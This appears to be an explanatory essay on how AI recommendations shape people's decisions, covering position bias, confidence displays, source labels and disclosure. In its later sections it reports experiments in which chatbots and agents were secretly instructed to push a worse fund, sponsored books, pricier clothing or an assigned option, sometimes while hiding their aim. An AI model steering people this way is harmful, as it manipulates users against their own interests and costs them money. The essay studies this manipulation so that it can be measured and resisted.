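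If two suppliers are equally good, it hardly matters to the buyer that the model picks the first, although it matters to the other supplier. The buyer is worse off if order makes the model pass over a better option. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured the advantage of being listed first by showing models two otherwise identical products and raising the price of the first until the model chose it only half the time. When the prices were equal, every model chose the first product almost always. For the models that responded to price, a premium of at most 3.2% cancelled the advantage, so they were doing little more than breaking ties. For GPT-4o mini it took 14%, which means a customer using that model could pay a tenth more for the same headphones because of the order in which they were listed.

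In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three small, older language models to pick the stronger of two candidates with résumés of similar quality, showing each pair in both orders. When both candidates were the same gender, the one in the favoured position won 94% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 89% with Llama 3 8B and 88% with Claude 3 Haiku. Order mattered far more than gender. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, chose the woman in about 55% of mixed-gender pairs.

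To separate tie-breaking from real distortion, Yin and colleagues used *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. In their illustration, option A is worth 5 to the model, option B is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Without randomness, whichever option comes first wins, even A (5.2 against 5.1), so each wins half the time across the two orders and the model looks indifferent. Adding a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option makes B win 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall, which reveals the preference for B.

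When the researchers raised the temperature in the actual experiments, they found hidden preferences of this kind. In one case the model picked one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other, although at zero temperature the order alone had decided between them. This shows that order can override the model's own ranking, but it doesn't show that the résumé the model preferred was better for the job. The researchers deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so the figures near 90% don't apply to résumés of clearly different quality.

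The direction of the bias also changed with the quality of the résumés. The models favoured the first résumé among strong ones and later résumés among weak ones. A recruiter therefore can't correct for the bias just by marking down whoever comes first.

Newer models may be less affected by option order. Wadi and Ma found that position affected agents' final choices mainly when the agents used little reasoning effort. More effort costs more money, though, and the person who approves the result may not know which effort setting the office pays for.

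### Two leanings in a row

The wheelchair purchase has two stages at which order can matter. Suppose suppliers X and Y are equally good. Because of how it reads its database, the model lists X first 80% of the time. The officer picks the first of two equal options 60% of the time. X then wins either by being first when she takes the first option, or by being second when she takes the second:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

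So X gets 56% of the orders. More generally, if the model lists X first with probability *m* and the officer takes the first option with probability *h*, then

P(X) = *mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*) = ½ + 2(*m* − ½)(*h* − ½)

The two leanings multiply. If either of them is zero, X gets exactly half the orders, however strong the other is.

| How often the officer takes the first option | X listed first 60% of the time | X listed first 80% of the time | X listed first 95% of the time |
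|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50.4% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 60% | 52% | 56% | 59% |
| 75% | 55% | 65% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 60% | 80% | 95% |

In the experiment by Cherep and colleagues, shoppers took the first product about 52% of the time. An officer who chose the top entry that often would cancel nearly all of the model's bias, while one who always confirmed it would pass the bias on in full. An officer between these extremes would reduce the bias but not remove it.

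A share of 56% is hard to notice. Out of 50 orders, X would get 28 and Y 22. It takes about 270 orders for a 56% share to fall outside the range that chance would produce 95% of the time. An officer who places one order a week would need more than five years to reach that number, and X would meanwhile benefit from the same tendency in every other office that uses the system.

The calculation assumes that X and Y are equally good and that *h* stays the same whoever made the list. If X is better, and she knows that the system tends to put good suppliers first, she has good reason to favour the top entry, and *h* should rise. A higher *h* also increases the effect of any bias that remains in the order.

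### Options that never reach the list

Coming last is much better than being left out. In the hotel audit, the bottom place still got about 19% of the recommendations on average. A hotel that isn't on the list gets none, however good it is. The chance that the officer orders from a supplier is

P(chosen) = P(listed) × P(chosen, if listed)

and order affects only the second factor.

Most recommendation systems narrow the field before they compare options closely. Baig and colleagues describe three stages in how an assistant chooses a hotel: it retrieves candidates, assembles a shortlist and selects from it. Their experiment covers only the last stage, because they supplied the five hotels themselves. They point out that when a hotel doesn't make the shortlist, its managers can't see that it lost or which hotels beat it.

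Hashemi and colleagues built this bottleneck into their own version of the Music Lab, with AI agents as the listeners. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, then read the lyrics of those four and decided which to recommend. An agent couldn't recommend a song it hadn't picked by title, however good the lyrics were. In some of these worlds the titles appeared in order of popularity, so a song's rank could affect whether an agent read its lyrics and was able to recommend it.

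The same can happen to people, for instance when a hiring tool grades applicants red, amber and green and the recruiter never opens a red file. The recruiter may compare the green applicants carefully and choose well among them. But if the strongest applicant was graded red, the recruiter can't learn that from the green files.

The purchasing officer is in the same position if the system searches 40 suppliers and lists five. She might choose the same supplier, for its price and repair record, in all 120 possible orders of the list. The order would then have no effect on her choice, but the cheapest reliable supplier might still be among the other 35. To find out, she would need to know which suppliers were eligible and why the system dropped the ones it did, or at least see a random few of those it dropped to compare with the list.

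## What does a displayed confidence level do to a person's own judgement?

The purchasing officer may see a percentage beside each of the five suppliers, and the caseworker sees 92% beside a recommended refusal. The figure could help them decide how much weight to give the recommendation, but it could also make them more or less sure of their own view for no good reason.

A percentage is the most exact way for software to express confidence. A colour band is coarser. If amber runs from 60% to 85%, files at 61% and 84% look alike, while one at 86% appears green. A verbal hedge such as "I am not sure" contains no number, so two readers may interpret it differently. When a fluent explanation has no hedge, readers have to judge its reliability themselves, and they tend to overestimate it.

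People can put too much trust in numbers they don't understand. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) describes an experiment in which 96 computing students and 53 online workers watched simulated robots cross a field of boulders and a river of lava. One robot gave reasons for its moves, another only announced them, and a third showed only numbers describing its current state. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted. The online workers took them as a sign of intelligence even when they couldn't understand them, and the students thought them more informative than they were.

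### Calibration and discrimination

A displayed figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the recommendation is right. The benefits office could check this by taking 300 old files whose correct outcomes it now knows and sorting them by the figure the software showed. The table gives invented results for two systems.

| Displayed confidence | Files | Right, calibrated system | Right, overconfident system |
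|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 52 |
| 75% | 100 | 75 | 61 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 75 |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the displayed confidence and the share of recommendations that were right, weighted by the number of files at each confidence level. Here it is 0 for the calibrated system and 14 percentage points for the overconfident one.

To help a person find wrong recommendations, the confidence figure has to *discriminate*, meaning that it tends to be higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones. Even a perfectly calibrated figure can fail to do this, as when software that is right on 92% of files shows 92% on every file. A common measure of discrimination, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

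The overconfident system in the table still gives confidence figures that help separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so a caseworker who knew its record could use them. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), one group of participants dealt with an AI that was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. Its figures were badly wrong as stated, but informative to anyone who worked out that they were reversed.

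### When the system disagrees and looks surer

Suppose the caseworker has read a file and is 80% sure that the office should grant the claim (B). The software recommends refusal (A) and shows 95% confidence.

Her odds for A are 20 to 80, or 1/4. The software's odds for A are 95 to 5, or 19. If we treat the two assessments as independent, we can multiply the odds:

1/4 × 19 = 4.75

To turn odds into a probability, we divide them by one plus the odds, which gives 4.75 / 5.75, or about 83%, for A. She should refuse the claim, although she was fairly sure of the opposite before she saw the recommendation.

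Now suppose that the software is overconfident, like the one in the table, and is right only 75% of the time when it shows 95%. Its odds for A are then really 75 to 25, or 3:

1/4 × 3 = 0.75

The probability of A is 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%, so she should have kept to B and granted the claim. The screen looks the same in both cases. A becomes the better choice when the software's true rate at that level passes 80%, because she is 80% sure of B.

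Her own calibration matters just as much. If she is right only 60% of the time when she feels 80% sure, her odds for A are 40 to 60, or 2/3. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 2 to 1, so A is about 67% likely, and she would do better to follow even the overconfident software.

Multiplying the odds assumes that her errors and the software's are unrelated, so that each assessment is separate evidence. This assumption often fails because both assessments are based on the same file. At one extreme, she has taken into account everything the software used, plus a letter it didn't have. Its recommendation then adds nothing, and she should stay at 80% for B. At the other extreme, the software is calibrated and has used everything she knows and more, so she should adopt its 95% for A. The 83% for A lies between these extremes.

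The calculation also assumes that A and B were equally likely before anyone opened the file. If four in five claims of this type fail, and both assessments already reflect that, multiplying them counts that failure rate twice. Dividing by the corresponding odds of 4 to 1 corrects for this and gives 4.75 / 4, or about 1.19, which makes A only 54% likely.

A caseworker won't do these sums 60 times a day. But to decide how much weight to give a displayed 95%, she needs some idea of how often the software is right when it shows 95%, and how much information it uses that she doesn't have.

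### Better-placed trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice rounds, each participant made 40 predictions, giving their own answer first and then choosing whether to keep it or use the model's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and these figures were well calibrated.

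Participants who saw the model's confidence figures used them sensibly. They switched to the model's prediction more often than participants who saw no figures when its confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. Those who saw no figures switched about equally often at every confidence level. The figures had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to use the model's prediction before seeing it.

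However, the final predictions were not significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the same cases were hard for both people and the model. Participants usually agreed already with the model's high-confidence predictions, so there was little to gain from trusting those more. Their own answers were no better than the model's when its confidence was low. Working alone, they got 65% right, against 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model at every confidence level.

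Half the participants knew the person's marital status, which the model didn't have, and this made no clear difference either. But the model was only about one percentage point less accurate without that fact, so knowing it gave them little advantage. A doctor's letter that the software never received could give a person a much larger one. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each combination of conditions, and could have missed a modest improvement.

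A high confidence level doesn't always persuade people. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), as its title indicates, concerns cases where people wrongly reject an AI's confident accusations. If this carries over to benefits decisions, a caseworker might resist a confident allegation of fraud more than a confident finding that a form is incomplete.

### Hedges and long answers

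People reading a language model's answer often see no confidence figure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared three models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. For multiple-choice questions, a model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. For short-answer questions, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false. Readers saw the question and the model's explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

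The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of 75% to 78%. The readers' estimates had AUCs of only 59% to 60%, so the explanations conveyed hardly any of the models' useful information about their own reliability. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were also generally too confident in the answers.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length of the answers. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while some answers were only the hedge, at about nine words. Readers responded strongly to the hedges, trusting the answer less when the wording expressed doubt. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUC was 54%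 with long explanations and 57% with the hedge alone).

This gives an office a reason to match the hedge to the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that does this by keeping only the responses where the hedge happened to fit and discarding the rest. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. But nobody used a system that hedged this way, and most readers knew little about the subjects. When readers answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right less often than the model (33% against 39%).

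The models in that experiment are old, and newer ones may hedge differently. But the effect of length comes from the reader, so there is less reason to expect it to disappear.

The effect also depends on which part of an answer carries the warning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on single tokens (words or parts of words), on relations within the answer, and on the answer as a whole. Token-level marks made people agree with the AI more often but no better at detecting its errors. Relation-level and answer-level marks made people less confident in their own final answers. With relation-level marks, people also clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, perhaps because they thought the marks made their own checking unnecessary.

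### Explanations that sound sure

The prescribing alerts and risk scores in earlier experiments gave a verdict with little argument, whereas language models can be used to write a long argument for any verdict. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested the effect of adding such arguments in a real competition for health projects run by the organisation MIT Solve. The 228 evaluators, including 72 experts, screened 48 entries. They judged some entries without AI and others after seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail, either alone or with a written rationale.

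With AI, evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation made no significant difference for objective criteria, but for subjective criteria it made evaluators follow the recommendation 12 points more often. Experts reacted much like everyone else.

An evaluator can check an objective claim against the application. With a claim about an entry's quality, there may be little to check except whether the argument sounds reasonable, and GPT-4 is good at writing arguments that do. Lane and colleagues stress that its rationales are plausible text produced in the same way as the recommendations, and do not reveal how the model reached its recommendations. They also recorded mouse movements. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they had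 a rationale to examine. Scrutiny may lead to overrides, or people who already disagree may look for reasons.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, covers 3,002 decisions and reports that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, so some of this agreement was presumably warranted. But the rationales increased compliance without further improving decision quality, and they may have led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional entries. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that explained recommendations may lead to worse decisions than unexplained ones, but the conference paper's own summary claims only that they were no better.

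A rationale helps the caseworker judge the case on its merits if it points her to a medical report on page nine that she would have missed. If it only makes the same recommendation sound more convincing, it influences her through presentation. Here, agreement rose with no gain in quality, which suggests that much of the effect came from presentation, although quality is hard to measure when the criteria are subjective.

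In an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, 50 professional analysts worked with the programming agent Claude Code throughout an assessment of an invented advisory scheme for farms, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. They had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had randomly assigned each agent an option to favour, without telling the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

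The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% versus 14%). Analysts who had already expressed a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed.

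Analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others, and 52% of those who answered the final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. They may have been partly right, because the recommendation itself changed much less. 54% supported extending the scheme to all farms when the agent favoured it, against 36% when it didn't. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* adds that the experiment covered only one task, with agents that the company had deliberately set up to take sides.

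Advice can also remove doubts that a person was right to have. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes a paper, not yet peer reviewed, by Valerio Capraro and his coauthors. They asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult a model declined 6%; in a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time and those without it 27.5%, but people with AI were 2.5 times as confident.

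The researchers had picked questions that the model nearly always got wrong, so this doesn't show that AI makes people less accurate in general. The drop in "I don't know" answers does seem likely to carry over. The caseworker's equivalent is sending a file back for more evidence, which she may do less often if every file arrives with an answer.

### How the approver's own confidence moves

The odds calculation treated the caseworker's 80% as fixed, but in practice it may depend partly on the figures she has been looking at. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people each make 120 income predictions of the kind that Zhang and colleagues used. People made the first 40 alone, the next 40 with an AI's predictions and confidence, and the last 40 alone again. They stated how sure they were of each of their own answers, and in the middle stage they did so before seeing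 the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. People were right about 64% of the time on their own.

During the middle stage, people's average confidence moved closer to the AI's. In the last stage, when the AI was gone, it remained closer than it had been at the start. This happened whether people made the final decision or watched the AI make it. Telling people after each question whether they had been right weakened the effect.

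Moving towards the AI's confidence made most people's calibration worse. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but still less confident than the AI. In the first stage, more accurate people also tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but there was no detectable relationship in the later stages.

Li and colleagues attribute the shift to imitation. But every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence, and nobody did the middle 40 predictions without an AI. People might have become more confident through practice, even though they didn't become more accurate. Some of the most confident people became less confident, which practice wouldn't explain, but a few such changes would occur by chance. A stronger test would show some people 65% confidence and others 95% beside the same recommendations.

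*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The kind of explanation they saw made no difference. Some of this effect may come from easy questions, which would make both people and the AI more certain.

A shift in self-confidence can affect whether people take advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases, from only 27 people, in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of cases when their confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and in 35.9% when it was at the highest. This is reasonable if their confidence is justified.

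A display of high confidence could eventually make the caseworker less willing to follow the software. Suppose the software is right 85% of the time on a certain type of file. If she is 80% sure of the opposite answer, the odds calculation gives a 59% chance that the software is right, and she should follow it. If months of seeing high figures have made her feel 90% sure, with no improvement in her accuracy, the same calculation gives 39%, and she keeps her own answer. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who were worse calibrated adopted less of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect, and their final decisions were less accurate overall, though these correlations were modest.

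### When a displayed figure helps

The best argument for showing confidence is that it can direct attention to doubtful cases. Suppose that 45 of the caseworker's 60 files show 97%, the other 15 show 77%, and the figures are calibrated. The average is still 92%, so we should expect about five wrong recommendations, with about 3.5 of them among the 15 files that show 77%. If she spends three minutes on each of the 45 files, she has 19 minutes for each of the other 15, instead of seven minutes for every file.

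Whether this reduces errors depends on how well she judges the files when she reads them carefully. If she gets 90% of the 15 files right, the expected number of mistakes falls from about 3.5 to 1.5. If she gets only 70% right, because the files that are hard for the software are also hard for her, it rises to 4.5. Participants in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues had trouble with the same cases as the software, but a caseworker who can phone the claimant's doctor may well be accurate enough to reduce errors.

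This plan also makes her less likely to find a wrong refusal among the 45 files with high figures, and there is probably at least one. The plan is still worthwhile if the figures separate correct refusals from wrong ones well, but if they are high on every file, they give her a reason to hurry through all 60.

Evidence from real workplaces is thin. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, and in 20 of them the participants were novices. Interventions meant to help people do this, such as explanations, worked in seven of the studies, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six.

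The limited evidence favours showing a figure when it tends to be higher for correct recommendations than for wrong ones on the kind of cases the office handles, and when the approver has knowledge that the software lacks and time to use it. She should also learn how her decisions turned out, since feedback weakened the drift in self-confidence that Li and colleagues found. The office can easily check the figure. In a review of 100 files that showed 95%, it should find about five wrong recommendations if the software is calibrated, and about 25 if the software is right only 75% of the time. It would have to repeat the check whenever the software or the mix of claims changes.

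## Does it matter whether people can see where the advice comes from?

A caseworker who sees a recommended refusal on her screen might want to know whether it came from the office's software, a colleague or an outside contractor. She might also want to know whose interest it serves, because a contractor who earns a fee for every refused claim has a reason to recommend refusal. And she might want to see the evidence behind it, such as a medical report. An office can show her any of these without the others. For example, the notice "prepared by AI" identifies the source, but not who gains from a refusal or the evidence behind it.

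### The same mark from a colleague or an algorithm

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers responded differently to a proposed mark when it was labelled as coming from a human or an algorithm. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and a checklist showing which of the five answers were right. The proposed mark was either too harsh (four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8) or too lenient (one was right, so the fair mark was 2). The researchers randomly attributed it to a human colleague or an algorithm, then asked the teacher what mark the exercise deserved.

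Their measure, the *grading fairness gap*, is how far the teacher's mark was from the fair mark, in either direction. A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0. In the harsh version, the average gap was 1.39 points when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.59 when it came from an algorithm, which is 14% larger. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of 1.39. The confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, or 8% to 36%. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

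A source label can be useful evidence if one source is more reliable than another, but here the checklist already determined the mark, so the 0.30 points are a fairly small effect of presentation. Even when the 5 came from a colleague, the average gap was nearly half of the original three-point error, which suggests that the proposed mark mattered more than its stated source.

It isn't clear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict algorithm seems competent, and in their statistical model perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect. But they asked about ability after the teachers had given their marks. They also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the algorithm's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

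The AI label made teachers intervene too little. A label could also make people intervene too much by putting them off good advice, but this experiment couldn't have shown that, because every proposed mark was wrong and teachers had no correct ones to change. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* (2026) reports errors in both directions, with AI labels making readers trust true social media posts less and false ones more. Those readers weren't professionals with a decision to make, though.

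There is better evidence that experts can underuse AI advice, although it doesn't come from changing the label. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people checking facts also responded too little to AI predictions, in large part because they overrated their own judgement. An office that warned everyone against the software because of the grading result could easily make this underuse worse.

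### An adviser with something to gain

Whose interest the advice serves should matter more than whether a machine wrote it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested this in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees, so the fund with lower fees was the right choice.

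If *x* is the amount paid in each period, *β* the fee on each purchase, *α* the share the provider takes at the end and *G* the growth of the index, the investor ends up with

(*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*) × *G*

Since *G* is the same for both funds, the market doesn't affect which one is better. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone paying in 45 units, A gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 and B gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.8, each multiplied by *G*. For someone paying in 100, A gives 89.2 and B gives 91.2. The two funds give the same return at about 66.7 units. Without advice, 63.7% of investors picked the better fund for the amount they had chosen.

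Other investors had to consult an adviser first. One group used a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. The investors didn't know about the instruction. A second group was told that the chatbot came from their bank and that a participant playing the bank would get a bonus depending on their choice. A third group chatted with another participant, who earned a commission if the investor picked a particular fund. A smaller fourth group chatted with professional financial advisers, who could earn a commission on the same terms.

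| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

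Compared with no advice, the neutrally presented chatbot raised correct choices by 23.6 points when it promoted the better fund and cut them by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so misreading the fees doesn't explain why it promoted the worse fund.

Averaged over the two instructions, about 61% of the investors with this chatbot picked the better fund, slightly fewer than without advice. But for at least half of these investors, the choice depended on which instruction the chatbot was randomly given. That comes close to capture, although the chatbot influenced people through arguments, which they can examine, rather than through a pre-ticked box or a position on a list.

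Being good at the task gave investors limited protection against bad advice. Among those who had invested enough to make fund B the better choice, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted fund A. Some of the 87.7% may have picked B just because its percentage fee was lower, without firmly understanding the choice.

Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the estimated benefit of disclosure was 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Disclosure may have helped a little, but most of the damage remained.

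However, the investors knew only that the bank had an interest, not which fund would earn it the bonus, so they couldn't tell whether the advice they received was self-serving. The bank's name may also have reassured some investors while the bonus worried others. Because the experiment changed both at once, it can't separate their effects.

### Shopping assistants that steer

In a shopping experiment, the label did identify the promoted product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people who paid no attention to sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

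With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take a sponsored book, the share rose to 61.2%. Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them, and 55.5% still chose one. The 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant, and the two groups took part a few weeks apart.

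The label may have done so little because marking a book as sponsored doesn't reveal that the chatbot is talking down the others. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but they also added caveats to their descriptions of the other books or described them flatly. Of all the techniques the researchers coded, these caveats and flat descriptions were the most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. This doesn't prove that they caused the choice, because the chatbots adapted their techniques to the conversation.

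Without the label, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias. A chatbot instructed to hide its intent was less persuasive (40.7%), but still much more persuasive than the search page, and only 14.6% of people noticed. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points. This could mean the chatbots had made people genuinely interested in the books. The sponsored books were selected at random, so there is no reason to think they were worse than the rest. The experiment therefore shows that chatbots can steer people's choices, but it doesn't show much harm.

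Zac and Gal did find that steering cost people money. They gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. People who used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items spent over a euro more on average than people who used ordinary search, for products with similar user ratings, a rough measure of quality. They spent more even though they trusted the AI less than the others trusted search. General wariness of AI evidently isn't enough to stop it from influencing a purchase.

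### When a summary replaces the file

Even if the caseworker knows that an AI system prepared the file and has no reason to distrust it, she may see only what the system passes on to her. A one-paragraph summary of a 40-page file leaves out nearly everything, so whatever determines what goes into the summary also determines which facts she can weigh.

In terms of the earlier criterion, her decision now depends on the merits *m* only through a summary of them, *s*(*m*). Let *m*₁ be a file with a decisive doctor's letter on page nine and *m*₂ the same file without it. If the summary omits the letter, then *s*(*m*₁) = *s*(*m*₂), and she will make the same decision in both cases, however carefully she reads the summary. This is similar to the problem of a supplier missing from a shortlist, except that here the option she ought to choose is on the screen and only the reason for choosing it is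 missing.

A summary can also keep the facts and change the tone. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI-written summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points.

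The researchers had picked examples in which the summary greatly changed the framing, for instance from negative to positive. Overall, only 26.5% of summaries changed the review's sentiment. If the other summaries had no effect, and every change in sentiment raised purchases by the full 32 points, the average effect would be about 8 points. The true average is probably smaller, since some changes must be less extreme than those chosen and some may lower purchases. The models were also small or old by current standards, and the participants only said what they would buy.

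Shopping assistants often go straight to a verdict. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), ChatGPT called a product "the best" in 73% of answers that named one, compared with 43% for Gemini, and used the first person in its recommendations in 79%, compared with 7%. Such an answer makes its source clear and may be sound, but it gives the buyer little information about which reviews it is based on or their criticisms of the product.

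If each sentence of the summary linked to the page it came from, the caseworker could more easily check that the cited evidence is there. But no sentence would link to the letter on page nine, so she would miss it unless she opened the file herself or the office had someone compare a sample of summaries with the full files.

### Suggestions inside one's own sentences

The caseworker also has to give reasons for her decision, and the software may offer to complete her sentences as she types. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to argue for one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that those who had the assistant were twice as likely as those without it to write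 a paragraph agreeing with its side. They were also more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation of how this happens. People who write with AI suggestions spend less effort searching their own memory for ideas and more on evaluating and developing those on the screen. A caseworker might reject every bad argument for refusal that the software suggests and still never think of an argument for granting the claim.

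*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this up in two experiments with 2,582 people, covering topics such as the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Again, people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice the slant. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions shifted opinions more than ready-made arguments did. If so, putting the view into their own sentences seems to have influenced people beyond any new arguments they learned.

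In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says that neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions, which surprised the team because both can protect people against misinformation.

Warnings worked better in the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, where people classified items with the help of a biased AI. In the first two, people who knew the AI's error rate, or had a general warning that it could be wrong, followed fewer of its wrong recommendations. In the third, the warning had no effect while people were using the AI, but those who had been warned repeated the AI's mistakes less often when they later worked alone.

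One likely reason for the difference is that a classification can be right or wrong, so a person who expects errors can look at the item again and find one. Someone who has just written a paragraph about the death penalty can't check in the same way how much of the opinion came from the assistant. The reasons in a refusal letter fall in between. The caseworker can check a date against the file, but it is harder to judge whether "limited evidence of need" describes the file fairly.

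### What a disclosure can and can't do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label naming the source with a fuller disclosure. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions: which position to argue for, what method to use, and that it should hide its aim.

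Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, 13.1 points with the label, and 6.3 points in the group that saw the instructions. The label probably didn't help because at least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it. This bears directly on Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot.

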